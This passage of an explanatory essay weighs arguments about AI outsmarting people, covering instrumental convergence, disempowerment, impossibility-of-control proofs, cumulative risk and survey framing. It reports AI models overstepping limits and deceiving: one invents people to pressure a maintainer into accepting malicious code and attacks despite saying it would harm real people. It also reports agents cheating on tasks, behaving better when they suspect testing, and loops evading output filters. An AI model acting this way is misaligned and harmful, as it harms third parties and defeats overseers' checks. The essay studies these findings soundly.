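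| The AI's goal | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Trade-offs matter much less if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An AI with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless the attempt required great sacrifices or the AI already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot hope for such control. In that world, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with no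 serious rivals, and much weaker for an AI that runs some shops under a bank's supervision.

Tarsney also remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about". That is true, but the figure would need support. He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he accepts that they might reliably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Neither he nor Thorstad thinks that counting possible goals can settle what a trained AI will do, so the behaviour of actual models matters a great deal.

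### What AI models did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute as counting 10 of 122 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that it ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic deploys with its generally released models. The other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

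In the worst case, which Paul Christiano described in Toronto, the model invented people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. This attempt to outsmart a person with different aims failed. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

During the incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. To find out whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the events in a simulation with no internet access. They paused the replay just before the attack and added statements to the model's summary of its work that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that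 an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the summary also had a section explicitly forbidding the attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

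This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer. A model that answers a moral question correctly may still act differently during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, though they could not test this. They also found that the models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but found no clearly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

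Less dramatic misconduct is common. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA on the results, gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

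| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate adds up over many tasks. If the shop owner gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100 tasks like those in the test, and the runs were independent, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

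The developer makes a difference, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, according to InternetUA. But models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's three had rates from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for five models on cybersecurity tasks. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the cheating to how developers train the models. If so, greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a model more likely to misbehave, though a more capable model could do more damage each time it does.

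### From misconduct to lasting aims

These cases are good evidence that AI models sometimes act against people's wishes, but much weaker evidence that the models have aims of their own. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was trying to complete the challenge AISI had given it, and the conflict was over the means it used. Suppose the owner tells her AI to cut the amount of unsold paint, and it deletes some tins from the stock records. It has cheated her, but it may have no aim involving paint once the task is over. If it kept hiding tins after she had put it in charge of staff rotas, she would have reason to suspect a lasting aim.

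An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Cheating that came from a fixed aim would not normally vary so much with the behaviour of others.

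Some of the effect did last. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. This gives some support to the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which treats minor cheating as a warning about situations with more at stake. But a lasting tendency to cut corners is different from a plan to gain power.

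However, the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require a lasting aim. An AI has a reason to avoid shutdown for as long as it pursues any goal, including one that people gave it. For an hour-long task, that reason lasts no more than an hour. If the owner tells her AI to maximise the firm's profits over ten years, it has a reason to stay in charge for ten years, and it matters less whether the aim is hers or its own. As people give AI longer tasks, the evidence from 2026 about how models treat obstacles becomes more relevant.

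Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. In the replays of the July incident, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better than earlier ones. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its behaviour. A low rate of cheating could have the same explanation, in which case the model might behave worse when it believed nobody was checking.

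Nobody knows how often serious misconduct happens in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped their role and used some form of deception. A list of known cases doesn't show how many went unnoticed, or how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases like four earlier break-ins to outside systems. The search found those four again and no others as bad or worse, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That suggests such break-ins are rare, but most of the records showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to break in anywhere.

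### Harm and disempowerment

Even a real conflict of aims may end without serious harm, as it did for the software maintainer. People can also suffer serious harm without losing control, or lose control without suffering in any other way. Disempowerment means losing the ability to steer one's own future, perhaps for good. The four combinations are easiest to see in the hardware firm:

| | The owner keeps control | The owner loses control |
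|---|---|---|
| Little other harm | The AI doubles profits, and she can still overrule it | The AI runs the firm well and pays her generously, but she can no longer overrule it |
| Serious harm | The AI orders faulty gas heaters that injure customers, and she switches it off | The AI strips the firm of its assets, and she cannot stop it |

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what it means for people to lose power to AI, and what would have to be true for AI's gain in power to cause that loss. AI can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. If the owner's AI became able to sell her investments, but always did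 so when she asked and never otherwise, it would gain power without reducing hers.

The harm from disempowerment depends on what people lose. Thorstad reports that Bales distinguishes three senses of the word and argues that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Losing control of a country's tax system to an AI would be a serious loss of power, but people could still choose their work, their friends and where to live. At the other extreme, Rendall and colleagues warn that losing control of humanity's future to far more intelligent agents could endanger our survival.

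The hardest case is a benevolent AI that rules well and cannot be removed. Some people think this would be a loss in itself, however comfortable everyone was, because making important choices, including bad ones, is part of what they value in life. Another reason they give is that people would have no security, because they could do nothing if the AI's goals changed or if it had misunderstood what was good for them. The owner whose AI pays her generously is in this position, because she would have no income if it stopped.

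Other people would accept the bargain. Billions already live under governments they can do little to change, and someone who is poor or in danger might reasonably prefer rule by a kind and competent AI. Cappelen and colleagues would count mild rule by an AI as survival, while Christiano would call it the end of human self-determination. Two people could therefore agree on everything an AI would do and still disagree about whether the sixth claim had come true, because only one of them counts the loss of control as a serious harm.

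## Testing the word "inevitably"

Suppose the owner of the hardware shops says that her AI will inevitably outsmart her. She could mean any of four things, and different evidence would prove her wrong about each.

| Meaning of "inevitably" | What the owner would be saying | What would prove her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True by definition | An AI that she could beat would not count as a general AI | Nothing |
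| Proved by logic or mathematics | No possible design or precaution could prevent it | A single one that does |
| Bound to happen given enough time | It will happen some day if she keeps the AI running | A risk that shrinks fast enough |
| Very likely on present trends | It will probably happen unless something changes | A change in the trend |

The fourth meaning is too weak for the popular claim, which allows no exceptions, although many people who say "inevitable" probably mean no more than that. According to *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity in "impossible". People use the word to mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had always meant the second.

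### True by definition

Yampolskiy's paper quotes many people who doubt that anyone can control advanced AI. One describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". Anyone who accepts this definition has to agree that a superhuman AI would escape. But if the owner's AI tried to keep hold of her investments and failed, a defender of the claim could reply that it wasn't superhuman. Since no result could count against the claim, it doesn't help the owner predict what any actual AI will do.

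The same thing happens if "general AI" is defined as whatever outsmarts us. If the owner defined a perfect lock as one that no burglar can open, it would be certain that no burglar will ever open a perfect lock, but she still wouldn't know whether any lock on her shelves is perfect.

In another quotation, the writer argues that superintelligences are smarter than us by definition, so we would not understand them and therefore could not control them. Only the first step is true by definition. The last step doesn't follow from the second, because a patient who doesn't understand his doctor's reasoning can still refuse an injection.

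### The halting problem

The best-known attempt at a mathematical proof is Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It relies on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish, such as one that adds up a day's sales. Others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program will finish. Turing proved that nobody can write one. A modern version of the proof goes like this:

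1. Suppose somebody has written such a checker.
2. Use it to build a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the checker answers no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker predicts that Contrary will finish, it runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it finishes.
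5. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then use a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose somebody had a harm checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any program, we could write a new one that first runs the old one in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the old one finishes, so we could use the harm checker on the new program to learn whether the old one finishes. That would give us a halting checker, which is impossible, so the harm checker is impossible too.

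For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and empty the shop owner's bank account if it finds one. To determine whether her money is safe, a harm checker would have to settle a conjecture that Christian Goldbach made in 1742. A perfect checker would have to settle every question of this kind.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program on any input and that it has at least one way to harm people. Under these assumptions, no control system could stop it in every case where it would do harm without also stopping it in some cases where it wouldn't.

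### From every program to one program

Turing's result means that no single method works for every program, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that some programs can still be predicted. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), bases its objection on this distinction. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof.

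Particular cases can be settled even when no general method exists, as an example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard prediction is now illustrates. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given tiny size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers. An earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), reported about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each program of that size stops, using a computer-checked proof.

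Engineers can also design a program so that people can check it. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but show how to build one with a guarantee. If an AI always finishes and its input has a fixed length, someone could in principle test every input. In practice there are too many to test, because even forty letters of text allow more combinations of bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A method that needs less computation is to pass the AI's output through a filter, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one.

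Suppose the owner's AI sets paint prices, and a filter it cannot alter changes any price below £5 or above £60 to £20. The owner can be sure that no tin will sell for £500, even if she knows nothing about how the AI works. But the AI could still ruin her by charging £60 for everything. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is deciding what the filter should approve.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* also warns that an AI in a loop can escape the guarantee. For example, a filter that approves each refund of up to £200 will also approve a thousand such refunds in a row. The paper suggests forcing the AI to stop after a fixed number of steps, but the AI may still do harm before then. The published title is easy to misread as saying that halting makes an AI safe, when halting only makes it possible in principle to check whether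 the AI is safe.

### The defenders' answer

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that people can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and the freedom to run any program. CSER answers that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do would not have to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. In principle, a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out for reasons others can often predict.

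A newer defence concerns AI that rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But he proves that if a rule for rewriting programs can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, under certain technical conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will keep it safe. He argues that using a second AI as the checker doesn't help, because someone would have to check that AI too.

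Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting guarantee. This goes further than his theorem, which again covers every program at once. Suppose a pricing program rewrites itself each night to charge the next price on a fixed list, returning to the first price after the last. It never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will charge only prices on the list. The owner's filter would also keep working no matter how often the AI behind it changed, as long as the AI could not change the filter.

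He regards such restrictions as sacrifices because each gives up some of the AI's freedom to change, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. The disagreement is therefore about whether a restricted AI would be useful enough and whether firms would accept the restrictions if their rivals did not, neither of which computability theory can settle.

The theory also does not imply that harm is certain. If every superintelligence were bound to harm people, a harm checker for superintelligences would be easy to write, because it could always answer yes. The problem is unsolvable only if some of the programs are harmless. Gumbau Mezquita says explicitly that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

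Yampolskiy also uses a paradox to argue that complete control of an AI through literal commands is impossible. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", obeying means disobeying, and disobeying also means failing to follow the order. But a shop owner could give a cashier the same order with the same result, and nobody would conclude that she had lost control of her shop. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, acknowledge that the proof applies equally to humans, and even to attempts at self-control. They list it as a non-rigorous proof that holds "under degenerate conditions".

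Yampolskiy's broader conclusion is that AI can be made safer but never 100 per cent safe. This is plausible, but bridges and people cannot be made completely safe either. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best we can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. In their 2016 version, they note that we use our phones every day without proof that no app will set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that we could be as confident about superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because an error that affects one case in a million hardly matters if cases come up at random, but matters a great deal if a clever opponent is looking for that case. This makes superintelligence more dangerous than ordinary software, but it does not make disaster inevitable.

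Even a paper with "inevitability" in its summary may make a much weaker claim than the popular one. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, offer a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable, meaning that nobody can force sufficiently general AI to agree perfectly with human values. But they think that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm humanity and that the main risk is people misusing it. They propose using many AIs with different aims so that none can dominate.

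### The argument from time

A small risk can become a large one if people take it often enough. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of permanently defeating people in each year that it hasn't already done so. The chance of people getting through a century undefeated is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of defeat is about 63 per cent. Over three centuries it is about 95 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the period gets longer.

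Now suppose that the yearly chance is 1 per cent for the first ten years, 0.5 per cent for the next ten, and so on, halving every decade. Adding up the yearly chances for all future time gives 10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...), or 20 per cent. The true total is a little lower, because defeat can happen only once:

1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × ...)^10 ≈ 18 per cent

More than half of that comes from the first decade. Anyone who got through the first century would face almost no further risk, however many centuries followed.

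| Yearly chance, starting at 1 per cent | Total after 50 years | Total after 100 years | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every decade | 17.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Doubles every decade | 96% | almost 100% | 100% |

The yearly chance would stay the same only if a century of experience left people no safer than at the start. That could happen if each improvement in safety made firms confident enough to release a more powerful AI, which cancelled the gain. For the chance to halve every decade, people would have to learn from failures that were not fatal, and safety methods would have to improve faster than AI became more dangerous. A ban could also lower the risk, but only if countries kept enforcing it. The chance would rise if AI gained ability and control faster than people learned to check it.

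Defeat can be certain eventually even if the yearly risk falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. The cumulative chance of defeat will approach 100 per cent, but it will take roughly 10^30 years to reach 50 per cent, long after the sun has died. An outcome can therefore be bound to happen and still be too distant to matter to anyone.

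Waiting also gives good events time to happen. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of defeat and a 1 per cent chance that people find a permanent way to prevent it. One of these will almost certainly happen eventually, but defeat will come first only about half the time. To show that defeat is inevitable, someone would have to argue that no permanent solution is possible, which is a claim of inevitability in the mathematical sense.

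### Inevitable only if somebody builds it

The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, like a label on a tin of paint thinner warning that anyone who drinks it will die. The warning can be true even if nobody ever drinks the thinner, and its purpose is to stop people from drinking it.

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, words its position more cautiously. It holds that human extinction is the "expected outcome" under two conditions, that researchers build superintelligence and that their understanding and methods are still close to today's. MIRI also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, so it does not consider the outcome inevitable regardless of what people do.

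MIRI's first reason is that AI will not stop at the human level. In about a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than brain cells fire, and adding computing power to an AI is easier than evolving a larger brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. MIRI's other reasons concern goals. A superintelligence would probably pursue the wrong ones, and instrumental convergence would then lead it to seek resources that people need.

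These reasons vary in strength. The evidence from Go makes it less likely that AI would stay at the human level for long, but Go, like chess, is weaker evidence about politics or business. The claim about goals is harder to test because nobody has a superintelligence to study.

Yudkowsky's pessimism depends partly on circumstances. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if there were 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure. He worries that people have much less time and may not get a second attempt. He has also argued that calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

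Critics reject different parts of the conditional. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first, which includes MIRI, expects people to lose control of superintelligence. The second expects the builders to keep control and use it to dominate their rivals. This group accepts that superintelligence would be immensely powerful but denies that it would escape. The third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning civilisation, so it doubts that AI will become that powerful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and describe the idea that AI could surpass human control as "highly contested".

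Anyone deciding what to do has reason to consider the chance that someone builds superintelligence separately from the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that someone builds it with today's methods, and a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 54 per cent. A treaty that cut the chance of anyone building it to 10 per cent would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 9 per cent, even though superintelligence would be just as dangerous if built. Someone who hears only that catastrophe is inevitable might not try to negotiate that treaty.

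### Who gains from calling it inevitable

If the danger depends on somebody building superintelligence, it matters whether that step is inevitable. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that it only seems so because of what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Companies predict that general AI will arrive within five to twenty years, which is soon enough to attract investment but far enough away to delay accountability. Investors then fund it, researchers join the companies, and governments hesitate to regulate. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

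He also argues that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that issue them. If people believe superintelligence is coming and might kill everyone, its builders can present themselves as the only ones able to keep it safe, and problems such as the automated monitoring of warehouse workers look minor. He thinks the important question is who benefits from making people believe that general AI is coming.

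It is worth asking who profits from the belief, but the answer can't show that the belief is false. If a hardware shop owner makes money from smoke alarms, that is a reason to check her figures about house fires, but her profit doesn't change how many houses burn down. Similarly, if a chief executive would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the announcement gives a listener no reason to raise or lower her estimate. Other evidence, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, does not depend on what the chief executive says.

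The argument from self-interest also fits some speakers better than others. MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and those companies would lose a great deal if governments did so. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might gain as much from denying the danger as from exaggerating it.

O'Sullivan's account of the self-fulfilling prediction is stronger, because it describes how belief affects events. If it is right, talk of inevitability makes it more likely that somebody will build superintelligence. But it also means the outcome depends on decisions about money, research and law, which people could make differently. He concludes that nothing about our technological future is inevitable except further change. This conclusion is more convincing when applied to people acting together than to a single shop owner, who may have to follow her rivals.

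## How the wording of the question changes the answers people give

The last of the eight claims is that people's answers reflect their views on AI and its risks, not the wording of the question. A framing effect occurs when a change of wording changes the answers, although the question still asks about the same thing. Suppose the owner of the hardware shops asks half her staff whether they would accept an AI that gets 90 per cent of their shifts right, and the other half whether they would accept one that gets 10 per cent wrong. If more people accept the first, that is a framing effect, because both descriptions fit the same AI. Researchers measure such effects the same way, by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

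Some changes of wording also change what the question is about. People should give a lower chance of a disaster by 2050 than by 2100, so different answers to those two questions are not a sign of confusion.

### Tasks or occupations

The best evidence about researchers comes from an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from 1,714 people reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast from 774 people reached a 50% chance in 2116.

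The two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Yet an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions asked people to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that people may have imagined physical work when thinking about jobs but not about tasks. Some may also have ignored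 the instruction about adoption.

The form of the answer mattered too. Half the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance at 17 years, and the second group's put it at 34. AI Impacts weighted the two groups equally to get 2047. The first group's answers alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the second group's about 2057.

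Averaging the answers to different wordings can't correct an error that all the answers share. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, and it did so in less than three.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, its lead researcher, Katja Grace (2025), wrote in an AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods that those results were coming soon.

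### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher got one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task.

| What the question asked for | People who answered | Share who gave at least a 10% chance | Median answer |
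|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effects will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| The chance that advances in AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| The same, with no time limit | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it, with no time limit | 661 | 51% | 10% |

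It makes sense that fewer people gave a high chance when the question set a limit of 100 years. The bottom row is harder to explain, because the median answer for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from advances in AI overall. Losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The gap between 47 and 51 per cent is weak evidence by itself, since with groups of this size chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

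The result in the top row is also odd. People answering that question had to assume that somebody will build machines able to do every task, which ought to raise the chance of disaster. The question also covered every extremely bad outcome, not only extinction and disempowerment. But it had the lowest share of high answers and an average of 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the version with no time limit. One difference is that people had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

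### Why listing possibilities changes a probability

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for this kind of pattern. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

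Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the ways it could come true. It usually increases support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one easier to imagine.

Suppose someone judges how likely the shop owner's AI is to get its way over her investments. The description "it will get its way" has a support of 2, and "it will not get its way" has a support of 8, so the judged probability is 2 / 10, or 20 per cent. The questioner then lists three ways the AI might succeed: it talks her out of selling, hires managers who side with it, or delays the sale until she gives up. If this list raises the support for the AI's success to 3.5, the probability becomes 3.5 / 11.5, or about 30 per cent. If the questioner instead lists ways she might prevail, such as calling her bank, and this raises the support for that side to 12, the probability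 falls to 2 / 14, or about 14 per cent. With both lists, it is 3.5 / 15.5, or about 23 per cent.

The five outcomes in the top row of the table may have had the same effect as the list of ways the owner might prevail, since four of them remind people of futures that are not extremely bad. Naming loss of control may have had the opposite effect by making one kind of disaster easier to imagine. Unpacking could also explain part of the gap between tasks and occupations, because someone who has just named a job that machines will struggle with has thought of a reason why full automation is still far off. AI Impacts did not design its questions to test this, so other differences between the questions may be responsible.

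Unpacking can raise an answer without making it worse. If the owner had never considered that an AI could choose her managers, she has learned something from the list. But a questioner who lists the possibilities on only one side can push the answer in that direction without saying anything false.

### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect comes from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, in which 912 college graduates estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million.

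The follow-up also showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The Institute had therefore changed two things at once. The form of the answer might have caused the drop, because people associate percentages with ordinary events and long odds with lotteries. Or the examples might have suggested what size of number to give. To find out, someone would have to test percentages and odds, each with and without examples.

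Neither answer deserves much trust. People who type 2 per cent may only mean "very unlikely", while those who choose 1 in 30 million are implying that extinction by AI is a third as likely as a given baby becoming president, which few of them could have had grounds to believe.

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, though perhaps a smaller one because of their training. In the FAQ, Grace gives reasons to doubt that the effect explains the 5 per cent median. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably met other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. And as far as she knows, only one study has observed the effect. These are good reasons, but nobody has reported giving AI researchers the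 "1 in X" version, which would test this directly.

### What worries researchers most

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

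Karanam answers her own question in her subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", but the result does not conflict with a median probability of 5 per cent. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, but all worry more about fraud because it is already happening. The median probability would be 5 per cent, and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

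The AI Impacts survey found both attitudes in the same group. In it, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven possible problems deserved. For the spread of false information, 86 per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme". More than 30 per cent chose one of those two answers for every problem, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Many people can therefore rate a problem as serious when they see it on a list, even if few mention it unprompted.

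The UCL figure also depends on how Karanam drew the categories. Another 4.0 per cent worried about alignment and control, and 1.0 per cent about disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 8.4 per cent, since one answer could fall into several of them. That is still a small minority, so Karanam is right that extinction is not the main worry for most of these researchers.

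### Conditions, thresholds and a corrected report

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if it progresses rapidly.

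Those experts also gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. So they think serious harm from AI is either likely or very unlikely, depending on what counts as serious. Their answers differ because the questions are about different events, not because of a framing effect. But a headline writer who called all of these events "disasters" could make the risk seem high or low by choosing which figure to report.

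The Institute itself once misdescribed the answers to one of its questions. In *Introducing LEAP*, its 2025 announcement of the panel, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress to the experts and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each at the end of 2030 as the closest match to what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose rapid progress.

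The share of votes an expert expects an outcome to receive can differ from the probability she gives that outcome. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid. She would then answer 23 per cent while giving rapid progress no chance. After readers pointed out that the Institute had confused the two, it corrected both its report and its announcement.

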